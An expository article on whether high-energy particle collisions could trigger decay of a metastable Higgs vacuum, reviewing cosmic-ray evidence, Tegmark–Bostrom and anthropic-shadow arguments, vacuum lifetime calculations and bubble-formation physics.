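The figure of 10¹¹ GeV holds only if the rays are protons. The Pierre Auger Collaboration tested this in *Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles above 10^17.7 eV* (2026), using 58,453 showers of particles that cosmic rays produced in the atmosphere over 17 years. Showers from heavy nuclei peak higher in the atmosphere than showers from protons, and the height of the peak varies less. Above about 2.5 × 10⁹ GeV, the average mass of the rays increases with energy. The collaboration calls its results strong evidence against the old assumption that the most energetic rays are mostly protons.

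This supports the safety of heavy-ion colliders but weakens the argument about higher energies. A nucleus divides its energy among its protons and neutrons, so when two iron nuclei of 10¹¹ GeV each collide head-on, each colliding pair of these particles has only 3.6 × 10⁹ GeV, which is below the instability scale. For two nitrogen nuclei of the same energy, each pair has 1.4 × 10¹⁰ GeV, just above the scale.

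Some very energetic protons may exist nonetheless. Suliga and Farrar (2026), in *Lightest and heaviest nuclei as keys to the origin of ultrahigh energy cosmic rays*, found that the Auger data fit much better if a separate group of protons extends to higher energies than the rest. In their model these protons reach at least 10¹⁰ GeV, so two of them could collide at 2 × 10¹⁰ GeV. That is only slightly above the estimated instability scale, which is uncertain and, according to Strumia, could be much higher.

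### Collisions inside the sources

Strumia argues that most of the collisions happen before the rays ever reach open space. The collision rate depends on the square of the density, so rays packed into the small region that accelerates them collide far more often than the same rays spread across the universe. He multiplies the count for open space by a boost factor,

B ≈ (1/N) × (τT₀/T²) × (R₀/R)³,

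where N is the number of sources, R is the size of each, T is how long it is active, and τ is how long a ray stays inside. T₀ and R₀ are the age and size of the universe, about ten billion years and ten billion light years. The largest boosts come from magnetars, which are neutron stars with extremely strong magnetic fields. If they accelerate rays within about 10 kilometres, and mostly in the first ten seconds after they form, the boost is around 10⁵⁹.

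That figure implies more energy than any neutron star could supply. It requires the density of rays inside the source to be about 10⁶⁰ times the average in space. At any moment, the rays above 10¹¹ GeV in a region 10 kilometres across would then carry roughly 10⁴⁹ joules, dozens of times the energy equivalent of the Sun's mass. The formula is wrong because it treats the rays as if they had spent the age of the universe in their sources, although a ray can leave a 10-kilometre region in about 30 microseconds. If instead the sources made all the rays now in space and each ray counts only while it is inside its source, the middle factor in the formula becomes τ²/(T × T₀), and the boosts shrink as follows.

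| Source | Size of region | Time active | Strumia's boost | Boost from time spent inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetar, just after forming | 10 km | 10 seconds | 10⁵⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Magnetar, whole active life | 10 km | 10,000 years | 10³⁸ | 10⁹ |
| Giant black hole in a galaxy's centre, close in | 300 million km | 100,000 years | 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| The same, on the scale of a galaxy's surroundings | 3 million light years | 100,000 years | 10⁶ | none |

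Many rays lose their energy in transit and are not counted here. Including them might raise the last column about a thousandfold. Strumia calculates that a boost of 10²⁰ would bring the highest collision energy above the instability scale, so his main point may still hold after the correction, but only if the sources are very small and very brief.

It is an open question whether they are. In *Source models of ultrahigh-energy cosmic rays*, Zhang (2026) reviews many candidates, including exploding stars, magnetars, merging neutron stars and giant black holes, and reports no clear source for the most energetic rays. Suliga and Farrar claim strong evidence that merging neutron stars are the source. In their model, the nuclei reach their highest energy about a day after the merger, when the debris is around a billion kilometres across. This is a hundred million times the width of Strumia's magnetar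 region, so the rays would be spread over 10²⁴ times the volume, though they would also spend longer in it. Suliga and Farrar's statistical evidence is for the extra group of protons, and they acknowledge that their analysis cannot show where those protons came from. The case for mergers therefore depends on no other source producing the same pattern.

Podlesnyi, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-high-energy cosmic rays require metal-rich sources*, still call the sources unknown. They used the Auger data to infer the mixture of elements leaving the sources. They estimated that the share of nuclei heavier than helium is at least three times as high as in ordinary cosmic rays from our galaxy, with a particular excess of elements between silicon and iron. None of the starting materials they considered accounts for it. Until astronomers identify the sources, nobody can say whether there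 is a boost of a factor of 10²⁰ or no boost at all.

### Experiments without a natural precedent

Even a very large boost increases only the number of collisions, not the energy of the particles. The most energetic ray on record had 3.2 × 10¹¹ GeV, and two like it would collide at 6.4 × 10¹¹ GeV, about 20 million times less than the Planck energy. Strumia points out that rays might have more energy near their sources, before they lose some to the microwave background, but he expects the acceleration process to have its own limit. In Suliga and Farrar's model, that limit arises because the nuclei radiate energy as magnetic fields bend their paths. Collisions at the Planck energy therefore remain untested.

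Collisions of many particles at once are untested even at much lower energies. Strumia finds that three cosmic rays might have met at energies near the instability scale, but this estimate assumes the densest magnetars, the case that requires an impossible amount of energy. Each additional ray lowers the expected number of such meetings by a factor of about 10^40.

Two colliding iron nuclei bring more than a hundred protons and neutrons together, but not closely enough to form the critical bubble. A nucleus is about 10⁻¹⁴ metres across, while the bubble's radius is a few times 10⁻²⁵ metres on Strumia's figures. Jaffe and colleagues point out that if total energy determined the danger, hitting a fastball would be more dangerous than any collider experiment.

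Cosmic rays also arrive from unrelated directions at unrelated times. An engineer could try to coordinate particles in ways that no known natural process does, for example by making Higgs bosons converge as a single inward wave, or by holding several beams of identically polarized electrons on one point. The survival of the universe also does not show that the vacuum is stable. According to Strumia, a collision of only a few particles would almost never trigger a decay even if it had enough energy, so we should expect to have survived the natural collisions even if the vacuum is metastable.

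### The hot early universe

If the early universe was hotter than the instability scale, it would have brought together the many particles needed to form a bubble, which cosmic rays cannot do. At a temperature equivalent to 10¹⁰ GeV, a volume the size of a critical bubble would have held many thousands of particles, all with about the right energy.

The evidence that the early universe reached such temperatures is indirect. Firm evidence comes from the present amounts of helium and other light elements, but these were set when the universe was much cooler, and frequent particle collisions before then erased most traces of earlier conditions. *Destroying the universe* gives two reasons for expecting much higher temperatures earlier. Inflation, a proposed burst of very rapid expansion, could have left the universe extremely hot when it ended. Thermal leptogenesis, a proposed explanation for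 why there is more matter than antimatter, works only at very high temperatures. Both are plausible, but neither is established, so they cannot support a safety argument on their own.

Collisions in the very early universe also provide little evidence about what the same collisions would do in cold, empty space today, because they took place in a hot medium where the fields had different values. Hut and Rees suggest that the universe might have cooled into a metastable state from a hotter one, and Hut places the changes that produced the present vacuum within the first second.

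Heat adds a barrier for the Higgs field because most particles become heavier as the field rises, so raising it in a dense hot gas takes extra energy. Strumia's formula for how much this suppresses decay gives a factor of around 10⁻²²⁰ for a critical bubble of about a thousand Higgs bosons. The observable universe contains only about 10⁹⁰ particles, including photons, so even a metastable vacuum should have survived the hot period. A cold, coordinated wave of Higgs bosons would not face this extra barrier.

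Inflation might provide a more direct test of whether the vacuum is metastable. It would have jolted the Higgs field at random, with larger jolts at higher energies. Mack and McNees argue that if astronomers confirmed that inflation happened at a high energy, the Higgs field would probably have been thrown into the deeper valley unless some unknown physics had stabilized it. Strumia is more cautious, because the result depends on which model of inflation is right and on how strongly the Higgs field interacts with gravity, neither of which is known.

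## The Tegmark–Bostrom bound and the objection to it

We can use the number of natural collisions to bound the risk of vacuum decay only if our survival is evidence that those collisions were harmless. But if one had caused vacuum decay here, nobody would be alive to observe it. Some researchers have therefore concluded that our survival tells us almost nothing about such risks, and two of them, Tegmark and Bostrom, proposed using the date of the Earth's formation instead.

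### Why survival may be weak evidence

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that our survival does not seem to rule out vacuum decay that destroys the average region of space every 10,000 years. At that rate, life on Earth, which is nearly four billion years old, would have had to escape about 400,000 expected catastrophes, and the chance of that is around 10⁻¹⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰. A probability that small would normally be enough to reject a hypothesis, but in a large enough universe a few planets would escape by luck, and all observers would live on those planets. They would look back on an unbroken history, just as observers in a safe universe do, so seeing such a history does not help anyone tell whether vacuum decay is this frequent.

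The universe would have to be enormous for this to work. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, put the number of habitable Earths in our past light cone at about 10¹⁸. With survival odds of 10⁻¹⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰, we should not expect one to survive. If nothing existed beyond that region, the presence of any observers would be strong evidence against frequent catastrophes. But nobody knows how far the universe extends beyond what we can see, so Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that does not depend on our survival.

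### Evidence from other planets and stars

Tegmark and Bostrom began with objects whose destruction would have left the Earth unharmed. If a strangelet or a black hole had consumed another planet in the solar system, the remnant would have kept the planet's mass, and its gravity would still disturb the orbits of the others. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has been consumed in 4.6 billion years. However, a collapsing planet might release particles that then destroy the Earth, and this evidence cannot rule that out because we would not be here to see the remnant.

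Observations of more distant objects narrow the loophole. Astronomers have watched planets pass in front of other stars and block some of their light, which a collapsed planet could not do. Stars should capture dangerous particles more easily than planets, yet many stars are more than ten billion years old. If the destruction spread from star to star more slowly than light, we would see growing dark spheres in the sky. Astronomers can directly measure how often asteroid impacts and exploding stars occur.

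None of this helps with vacuum decay, because we would see another region's destruction only at the moment of our own. We would see a sky full of intact stars whether decays were common or rare.

### The calculation from the Earth's formation date

Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the fact that the Earth formed rather late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decays were frequent, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier.

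Let τ be the average time between catastrophes at a given place. If they strike at a constant rate, the chance that a region is still intact at time t is exp(−t/τ). For a planet that forms at time t_p and takes a further time t_o to produce observers, the chance is

exp(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = exp(−t_p/τ) × exp(−t_o/τ).

Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve. But if that time does not depend on when the planet formed, the second factor has the same average for early and late planets, and it drops out of any comparison between them. The formation dates that observers find for their own planets therefore follow the distribution

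f*(t_p) ∝ f(t_p) × exp(−t_p/τ),

where f(t_p) is the rate at which habitable planets form.

Suppose that half the planets in a universe formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang and half formed 9 billion years after it, and that observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve on each.

| τ (billions of years) | Early planets that last long enough | Late planets that last long enough | Share of observers on late planets |
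|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophes | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 38% | 26% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.007% | 0.0001% | 1.8% |

An observer on a late planet has some reason to doubt that τ is as short as a billion years, because if it were, few observers would be on late planets. The argument works even though every observer in the table has survived.

Tegmark and Bostrom took f(t_p) from a 2004 model of planet formation. If τ were 2.5 billion years, only 5 percent of observers would live on planets that formed as late as the Earth or later. The share would be 1 percent at 1.6 billion years and 0.1 percent at 1.1 billion years. They therefore ruled out a rate of more than about one catastrophe per billion years at 99.9 percent confidence.

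The 99.9 percent confidence level means that a date as late as ours would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if τ were 1.1 billion years, not that τ has a 99.9 percent probability of being longer. Tegmark and Bostrom also overstate the result when they conclude that a natural catastrophe is "highly unlikely" to annihilate life on Earth in the next billion years. If τ were 2.5 billion years, which their 95 percent limit only just excludes, the chance of destruction in that time would be 33 percent. The bound does show that the risk in any one year or century is very small.

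The result also depends on the model of planet formation. Tegmark and Bostrom expected uncertainties in the model to change the result by about 20 percent, but later models differ by more than that. According to *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015), about 77 percent of the stars in our galaxy that might support complex life are older than the Sun, by 3.13 billion years on average. The 2004 model put the average at about one billion years. A longer head start for the older planets strengthens the bound, because it makes Earth's late formation more surprising if catastrophes are frequent. Lapi and colleagues' estimate would weaken the bound, because they find that only a few in ten habitable Earths are older than ours.

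The Earth's late formation can show that catastrophes are not too frequent, but not that they never happen. *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (2015) estimates that the Earth formed after 80 percent of the Earth-like planets that now exist but, if stars continue to form, before 92 percent of those that will ever form. The Earth would then be early in the whole history of planet formation, which is slightly easier to explain if something cuts that history short.

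### Kent's objection

Tegmark and Bostrom used their result, that natural catastrophes of this kind occur less than once per 10⁹ years, to bound the risk of collider accidents. The Brookhaven panel that reviewed RHIC had estimated that nature would trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. Together, these imply an annual risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹².

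Adrian Kent, who had criticized the RHIC reviews, replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the calculation contains a basic error, because a planet cannot be destroyed before it exists. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is exp(−4.6/τ), with τ in billions of years, regardless of when it formed. In the two-date example, early and late planets would then survive equally often, and half the observers would live on late planets at every value of τ, so we could not infer the rate from the Earth's formation date.

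According to Kent, the factor exp(−t_p/τ) is justified only for a catastrophe that would prevent a planet from forming as effectively as it would destroy one that had already formed. A black hole or strangelet that arrived before the solar system formed would probably not stay nearby, and an asteroid can sterilize a planet only after the planet has formed. Hostile robots colonizing space, another of Tegmark and Bostrom's examples, would be unlikely to wait billions of years for a planet to form.

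Vacuum decay is not on Kent's list of counterexamples, and it meets his condition. No habitable planet can form in a region after a bubble has passed through it, so a planet that forms late needs its region to have stayed intact for longer than one that forms early. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay. The factor is also valid if the danger began after the Big Bang, for instance when the first sources of cosmic rays appeared, because a safe period before the earliest planets formed benefits all planets equally and cancels out.

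Kent's criticism of the collider figure is harder to answer. He points out that the Brookhaven panel's ratio of a thousand depends on assumptions about how strangelets form, and that under more cautious assumptions the ratio is only ten. To defend a limit of 10⁻¹², one would need to show that the probability of the cautious assumptions being right is well below 10⁻¹², and nobody has done so. Kent also disputes that 10⁻¹², which is a thousand times his earlier annual limit of 10⁻¹⁵, is "reassuringly small" when the accident would kill everyone and prevent all future lives.

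### A growing target

A constant rate is too simple an assumption for vacuum decay. Even if bubbles form at a fixed rate in each cubic metre, the risk at any given place grows as the universe ages, because bubbles can reach it from a larger volume of space. Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to Tegmark and Bostrom that for most of the universe's history the relevant volume of space and time has grown as the fourth power of its age. The survival factor then becomes exp(−(t/τ)⁴), which falls much more steeply. In the two-date example with τ at 10 billion years, the share of observers on late planets drops from 40 percent to 7 percent, so the Earth's late date becomes stronger evidence. However, the time observers take to evolve no longer cancels out, so the exact limit depends on that unknown time.

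In *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, Page (2006) used our late arrival in the same way. He argued that the low probability of surviving until today matters less than the rate of decay today, since observers need a few billion years to evolve. If the present rate were several decays per billion years, it would be odd that we did not appear earlier. Page did not calculate the distribution of formation dates, and the upper limit he suggested for the decay rate is deliberately loose, allowing a half-life of only 86 million years from now.

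The growth in exposure also makes the past a poorer guide to the future. In *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time*, Kashyap, Mondal and colleagues (2015) calculate that the rate at which bubbles reach a given place is now 3.7 times its past average and will eventually be 56 times that average. A past average of one decay per 13.8 billion years would therefore mean one per 3.7 billion years now and one per 250 million years in the distant future. This affects forecasts of spontaneous decay but not limits on the danger of each collision, which depend only on how many collisions have already happened within our past light cone.

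### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the worry about survival to all catastrophes that could have prevented our existence. In its simple model, a disaster such as a giant volcanic eruption has probability P in a given period, and humanity survives it with probability Q. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, half of all histories contain no eruption and another 5 percent contain one that humanity survives, so one in eleven surviving populations has an eruption in its past. The true probability is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors see.

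The discrepancy grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and for vacuum decay Q is zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that past survival should give us no confidence about such events. They criticized Hut and Rees and the LHC safety review for relying on past survival. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) had already made the same criticism of Hut and Rees. Ćirković and colleagues accepted the Tegmark–Bostrom bound because it uses the Earth's formation date.

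Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow does not affect estimates of risk. Survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but their long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. In his model these two effects cancel exactly. Someone who flips a coin a thousand times and gets only tails should conclude that heads is very unlikely, and Thomas thinks we should reason the same way about a long history without fatal disasters.

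Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth's history and is in no danger from its volcanoes. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so nobody would object if she treated its survival as evidence. An inhabitant of the Earth can know everything she knows about the eruptions. He differs only in knowing that he is the one on Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the inhabitant's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

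The comparison fits vacuum decay less well, since a bubble that destroyed the Earth would destroy Mars too. Thomas's more general argument does not depend on a surviving witness. He holds that the weight of evidence depends on what we know, not on whether we could have learned something else. He applies this directly to vacuum decay. The chance that our region would last 13.7 billion years is exp(−13.7/τ), again with τ in billions of years, which is below 5 percent if τ is less than about 4.5 billion years. The same formula gives limits at the other confidence levels.

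| Confidence level | Shortest τ allowed by the formation date (billions of years) | Shortest τ allowed by plain survival (billions of years) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 2.0 |

### Reasoning about one's own existence

The choice between the two columns depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which philosophers have not settled. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) describes two rival rules. One, the self-sampling assumption, is that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Tegmark and Bostrom's method fits this rule because it calculates the share of observers in a given universe who would find a date as late as ours. Under this rule, having few observers does not count against a universe in which nearly all regions decay, as long as it has some.

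Under the self-indication assumption, we should reason as if we were picked from all possible observers, which favours universes that contain more of them. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) adds that we should count only observers who share our information, including how long after the Big Bang we live. For vacuum decay, their number is proportional to exp(−13.7/τ), the same expression that Thomas uses. A universe with τ at 10 billion years would have more than 200,000 times as many such observers as one with τ at 1 billion, so our existence would favour the safer universe by that factor. In the two-date example, finding ourselves on a late planet favours it by a factor of only 22.

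Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?* examined several arguments for the self-indication assumption and found them flawed or inconclusive. Thomas does not rely on that assumption. He holds that we should match our beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and that we need not first settle what someone ignorant of their own identity ought to believe, though he acknowledges that this is controversial. For vacuum decay, the disagreement changes the limit on τ by less than a factor of two, provided one accepts the formation date as evidence.

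### What the bound implies for experiments

For vacuum decay, the annual limit of 10⁻¹² is much weaker than it needs to be, because the ratio of a thousand leaves out most of the natural collisions that could have destroyed us. If τ is 1.1 billion years, we would expect about 12 decays to reach a given place in 13.7 billion years, whereas the simple survival argument allows about one. Correcting for the selection effect therefore weakens the cosmic-ray limits by a factor of about 12. For ten years of collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy, the limit rises from 2 × 10⁻³⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, which is still negligible by any standard Kent considered.

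At 10¹¹ GeV the limit was already weak, and the correction loosens it from about one decay in a few thousand collisions to one in several hundred. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound covers accelerators only as long as equivalent events happen more often in nature, and that it does not generally apply to disasters that require new technology. Even a perfect correction for selection effects would set no upper limit on the risk from experiments without a natural precedent, such as collisions at the Planck energy.

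## Colliding particles at the energy where the Higgs field may become unstable

Natural collisions provide little evidence about the danger of collisions near the instability scale, so a civilization planning a collider for these energies would have to rely on theory. It would need to know whether the Higgs field is in a false vacuum and, if so, whether a collision could make a critical bubble.

### Why the potential may turn downward

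At large field values, the Higgs potential is very nearly V(h) = λh⁴/4, where h is the value of the field and λ, the self-coupling, measures how strongly Higgs bosons interact with one another. Like other interaction strengths in quantum field theory, λ changes with energy because fluctuations of other fields contribute to it. If λ were a fixed positive number, the potential would keep rising with h and the vacuum would be stable. But fluctuations of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, lower λ as the energy rises. According to *Emergent Gauge Symmetries in Particle Physics and Cosmology* (2026), λ at very high energies is generally lower if the top quark is heavier and higher if the Higgs boson is heavier.

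The measured masses are close to the boundary between λ crossing zero and λ staying positive. *The cosmological constant and scale hierarchies with emergent gauge symmetries* (2024) gives an example with a Higgs mass of 125 GeV, where λ crosses zero at around 10¹⁰ GeV if the top quark's mass is 173 GeV, but stays positive up to the Planck energy if it is 171 GeV.

Strumia approximates the coupling near the instability scale as

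λ(h) ≈ −b ln(h²/(√e × h_top²)), with b ≈ 0.00095,

where h_top is the field value at the top of the barrier. The potential falls back to zero at 1.28 times h_top. At twice h_top, it is already 28 times as far below zero as the top of the barrier is above it.

### What the latest measurements imply

*Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Hiller, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) calculates how far each measured quantity would have to be from its best estimate for the vacuum to be stable, with the others held at theirs.

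| Quantity | Measured value | Value needed for stability | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs mass | 125.20 ± 0.11 GeV | above 127.85 GeV | 24 |
| Top mass, from how often collisions make top quarks | 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV | below 171.10 GeV | 1.9 |
| Top mass, from the particles top quarks decay into | 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV | below 171.10 GeV | 5.1 |
| Strength of the strong force (which binds quarks) | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | above 0.1213 | 3.7 |

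The two values for the top quark's mass agree, but they give very different degrees of confidence that the vacuum is metastable. The method based on decay products is more precise. *Thirty years after the discovery of the top quark* (2025) gives 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV as the best combined value from the two main LHC experiments. However, this method matches data to computer simulations, and the mass parameter in a simulation may differ slightly from the mass that the stability calculation requires. Early estimates of this difference were about 1 GeV, which would be enough to undermine the result, while some later ones are below 0.1 GeV.

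A stable vacuum also requires a smaller error in the measured top mass if the measured strength of the strong force is slightly off too. Allowing for both errors, Hiller and colleagues found that the less precise measurement of the top mass is under two standard deviations from stability and the more precise one is about three. Bosse, Hiller and colleagues (2026) still conclude in *Constraining the real singlet extension of the SM* that a stable vacuum cannot be ruled out.

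Better measurements could settle this. Hiller and colleagues estimate that the uncertainties would have to shrink by a factor of two to three. Baer and Barger expect that an electron–positron collider could measure the top mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV by scanning the energies at which pairs of top quarks first appear. Any civilization able to build a 10¹⁰ GeV collider could make that measurement long beforehand.

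The instability scale is uncertain too. Using 2024 data, Hiller and colleagues found that the coupling turns negative at 2.1 × 10¹¹ GeV, or at 5.3 × 10¹¹ GeV when they included further quantum corrections. The figure depends partly on a mathematical convention, but the usual value of 10¹⁰ GeV could be too low by a factor of about 50.

### How long the vacuum would last undisturbed

If the vacuum is metastable, it will eventually decay on its own. *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) gives the first complete calculation of how long that would take. The decay rate contains the factor exp(−8π²/(3|λ|)), which is largest where λ is most negative. With the paper's inputs, λ reaches its lowest value, −0.0138, at 3 × 10¹⁷ GeV. The exponent there is about −1,900, which makes the factor about 10⁻⁸²⁶.

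Their full decay rate, after several smaller corrections, is 10⁻⁷⁷³ GeV⁴. The volume of our past light cone (its extent in space multiplied by its extent in time) is 3.4 × 10¹⁶⁶ GeV⁻⁴. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰⁶ that a bubble would have formed there by now.

Andreassen and colleagues express the same rate as a lifetime of 10¹⁶¹ years. This means we should expect about one bubble in a region 10¹⁶¹ light years across over 10¹⁶¹ years. They are 95 percent confident that the lifetime is longer than 10⁶⁵ years.

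*Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues, 2024) corrects earlier calculations that overcounted some fluctuations of the W and Z bosons. The correction makes the calculated decay rate a million times higher, but new measurements change it far more. With 2024 inputs, the rate is 10⁻⁸⁷¹ per billion years in a cube 3.26 billion light years on a side, which gives a lifetime of about 10²²⁷ years by the same definition as before. A shift of one standard deviation in the top quark's mass changes the exponent of the rate by around 200, so the exact lifetime is unknown, but it is enormous throughout the likely range.

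### What undiscovered particles could change

These results assume that the Standard Model remains accurate at energies far beyond any experiment. *Destroying the universe* argues that it probably does, because indirect searches have found no sign of new physics up to high energies, apart from neutrino masses. But a single new particle could make the vacuum stable. Bosse and colleagues added one that interacts with the Higgs field with strength a₂. To a first approximation, it adds a₂²/(2(4π)²) to the rate at which λ changes with energy. This contribution is positive whatever the sign of a₂, so it counteracts the top quark. A strength of 0.2 brings the measured masses close to the stable region, and 0.6 puts them inside it by five standard deviations.

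New physics could also make the vacuum less stable. Andreassen and colleagues point out that unknown particles at any energy, however high, could open another route to a lower-energy vacuum. So they say nobody can sensibly estimate a minimum lifetime for the vacuum that allows for new physics.

The deeper vacuum also depends on unknown physics. Sengupta, Stojkovic and Dai (2025), in *The Signals of Doomsday I*, distinguish the field value at which λ turns negative from the generally much higher value at which the potential reaches its new minimum, about 9 × 10¹⁶ GeV in their example. The position of the minimum affects what happens inside a bubble, but the energy needed to start one depends mainly on the barrier near the instability scale.

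### The energy and contents of a critical bubble

Strumia calculated what happens to a ball of raised Higgs field that starts at rest, with height h₀ at its centre and radius r₀. The ball grows only if h₀ exceeds h_top, so that the centre is past the barrier, and the ball is wide enough that h₀r₀√|λ| is greater than about 1. If it is narrower, the energy stored in the slope of the field pulls it apart.

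These conditions imply a minimum energy of roughly 4πh_top/√|λ|. Each Higgs boson in a ball of radius r₀ has an energy of about 1/r₀, in units where ħ and the speed of light equal 1. Dividing the total energy by 1/r₀ shows that the ball must contain at least about 4π/|λ| bosons.

Strumia's computer simulations confirm these estimates. For an instability scale of 10¹⁰ GeV, the lowest-energy critical bubble has an energy of 3 × 10¹² GeV, or about 500 joules, ten times that of the most energetic cosmic ray on record. At the highest value that Hiller and colleagues give for the scale, the energy would still be only around 20,000 joules.

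The number of bosons needed is a much greater obstacle. The bubble with the least energy contains about 2,300 of them, and no shape that Strumia tried works with far fewer than 1,000. Giving each boson more energy does not reduce the number. Raising the instability scale does not change it, since the number depends only on b.

### Why a collision of two particles almost never makes one

A critical bubble behaves like a classical wave, with a definite shape and many quanta moving in step. The number of quanta in such a wave is uncertain. If the average is N, the chance of finding none is exp(−N), which measures how closely the wave resembles empty space. Two colliding particles are almost as different from the wave as empty space is, so the chance that they turn into it is also of order exp(−N). For N = 1,000, this is about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

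We can combine this with the number of natural collisions. Strumia puts that number below exp(160), or 3 × 10⁶⁹, under his most optimistic assumptions about cosmic-ray sources. The true number must be lower, but his figure serves as an upper limit. The expected number of decays that these collisions would have caused is

exp(160) × exp(−1,000) = exp(−840) ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁵.

A machine that made a billion collisions a second for ten billion years would make about 3 × 10²⁶ collisions. Its chance of triggering vacuum decay in that time would be around 10⁻⁴⁰⁸.

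The weak point in this argument is the exponent. Mikhail Voloshin calculated it in 1994 for bubbles with thin walls, and Strumia repeated the calculation. One part of the exponent comes from the particles turning into a small bubble, and the other comes from that bubble tunneling through the remaining barrier. Enough energy removes the second part but not the first, so at best the collision reduces the exponent to 16 percent of its value for spontaneous decay.

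If the same reduction applied to an exponent of 1,000, it would lower it to 160, and the most optimistic estimate of the number of natural collisions would exactly cancel the suppression. But the thin-wall approximation does not apply to the Higgs field. Strumia cites a numerical study of thick-walled bubbles in a similar potential, which found that almost all of the suppression remains. In his own simplified calculation, which fixes the shape of the bubble in advance, he finds no reduction. He acknowledges that such calculations cannot capture the full problem.

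Even the thin-wall reduction would probably leave a wide margin. Just above the instability scale, λ is only slightly negative, so the exponent for spontaneous decay is much larger than 1,000. Strumia's formula for λ gives an exponent of about 6,700 at 10¹¹ GeV, and 16 percent of that is still more than 1,000. Strumia estimates that if there is no reduction, collisions would begin to speed up the decay only near the Planck energy.

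### The proposed Higgsplosion

Some physicists have argued that very energetic collisions could produce large numbers of Higgs bosons easily, an effect they call Higgsplosion. The standard approximation, perturbation theory, treats a collision as a series of simple interactions between a few particles. In this approximation, the probability of making N Higgs bosons scales roughly as N!(λ/4π)ᴺ. Going from N − 1 bosons to N multiplies the probability by Nλ/4π, so it falls until N reaches about 4π/λ and then rises with each extra boson.

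But perturbation theory becomes unreliable at about the same value of N, which for the Higgs field is around 1,000, the number of quanta in a critical bubble. Strumia discusses a toy model without space or time, in which the exact answer is an ordinary integral. Perturbation theory predicts the same rapid growth in this model, but the exact result remains exponentially small. That many quanta together form a classical field, which approximations that start from nearly empty space no longer describe.

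The toy model does not show what happens when N is close to 4π/λ. For this range, Strumia cites a separate calculation in ordinary space and time, which also finds an exponentially small probability. He notes that the production of black holes above the Planck energy should not be suppressed in this way, because a black hole can have an enormous number of internal states. He adds that speculative new physics, which some theorists call classicalization, might also remove the suppression for the Higgs field.

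### Why heat does not help

An experimenter could try to supply the missing quanta by colliding thousands of particles at once. Without careful coordination, however, the collision would produce a small, extremely hot fireball, which would create the same barrier as the heat of the early universe. In effect, the Higgs boson would gain a mass of about 0.35T, where T is the temperature in energy units.

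A higher temperature does not overcome this barrier. For a Higgs boson of mass m, forming a critical bubble takes an energy of about 19m/|λ|, which is about 6.6T/|λ| in the fireball at temperature T. The chance that heat supplies an energy E is roughly exp(−E/T), so the temperature cancels and leaves exp(−6.6/|λ|). Even with λ at −0.0138, the lowest value that Andreassen and colleagues found, the chance is only about 10⁻²⁰⁸.

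Dense cold matter has the same stabilizing effect. According to *Destroying the universe*, even the core of a neutron star is far below the density that could plausibly shift the Higgs field enough.

### Coordinated beams

The exponential suppression applies when a few particles have to turn into a thousand quanta moving in step, but it would not apply if the quanta were already in step when they arrived. In Strumia's simulations, an inward-moving spherical wave of about 1,000 Higgs bosons forms a bubble at the centre, which grows if the wave is slightly stronger and dissolves if it is slightly weaker. This requires no tunnelling, so the known laws of physics allow someone to destroy a metastable Higgs vacuum deliberately.

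Strumia calls the two methods, converging Higgs bosons and polarized electron beams, "futuristic and unrealistic speculations". The bosons would have to come from a very large number of colliders, and the electron beams would have to run until a Higgs wave built up where they met. In his simulation, the electron beams triggered a decay, but a source about 10 percent weaker did not. He says he made approximations and chose favourable conditions, and that only a full computation could show whether the method works. He credits the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT with helping on the additional work for the paper's 2026 revision.

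Both methods are far beyond any known technology because they need particles of roughly 10⁹ GeV or more, at least 150,000 times the energy of a proton in the LHC. *Destroying the universe* estimates that a straight accelerator for suitable muons (heavier relatives of the electron) would be about 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon, though it finds no barrier in principle. Lower energies would make the task harder. At around 1,000 GeV, an experimenter would need about 10²¹ Higgs bosons, which would decay too soon.

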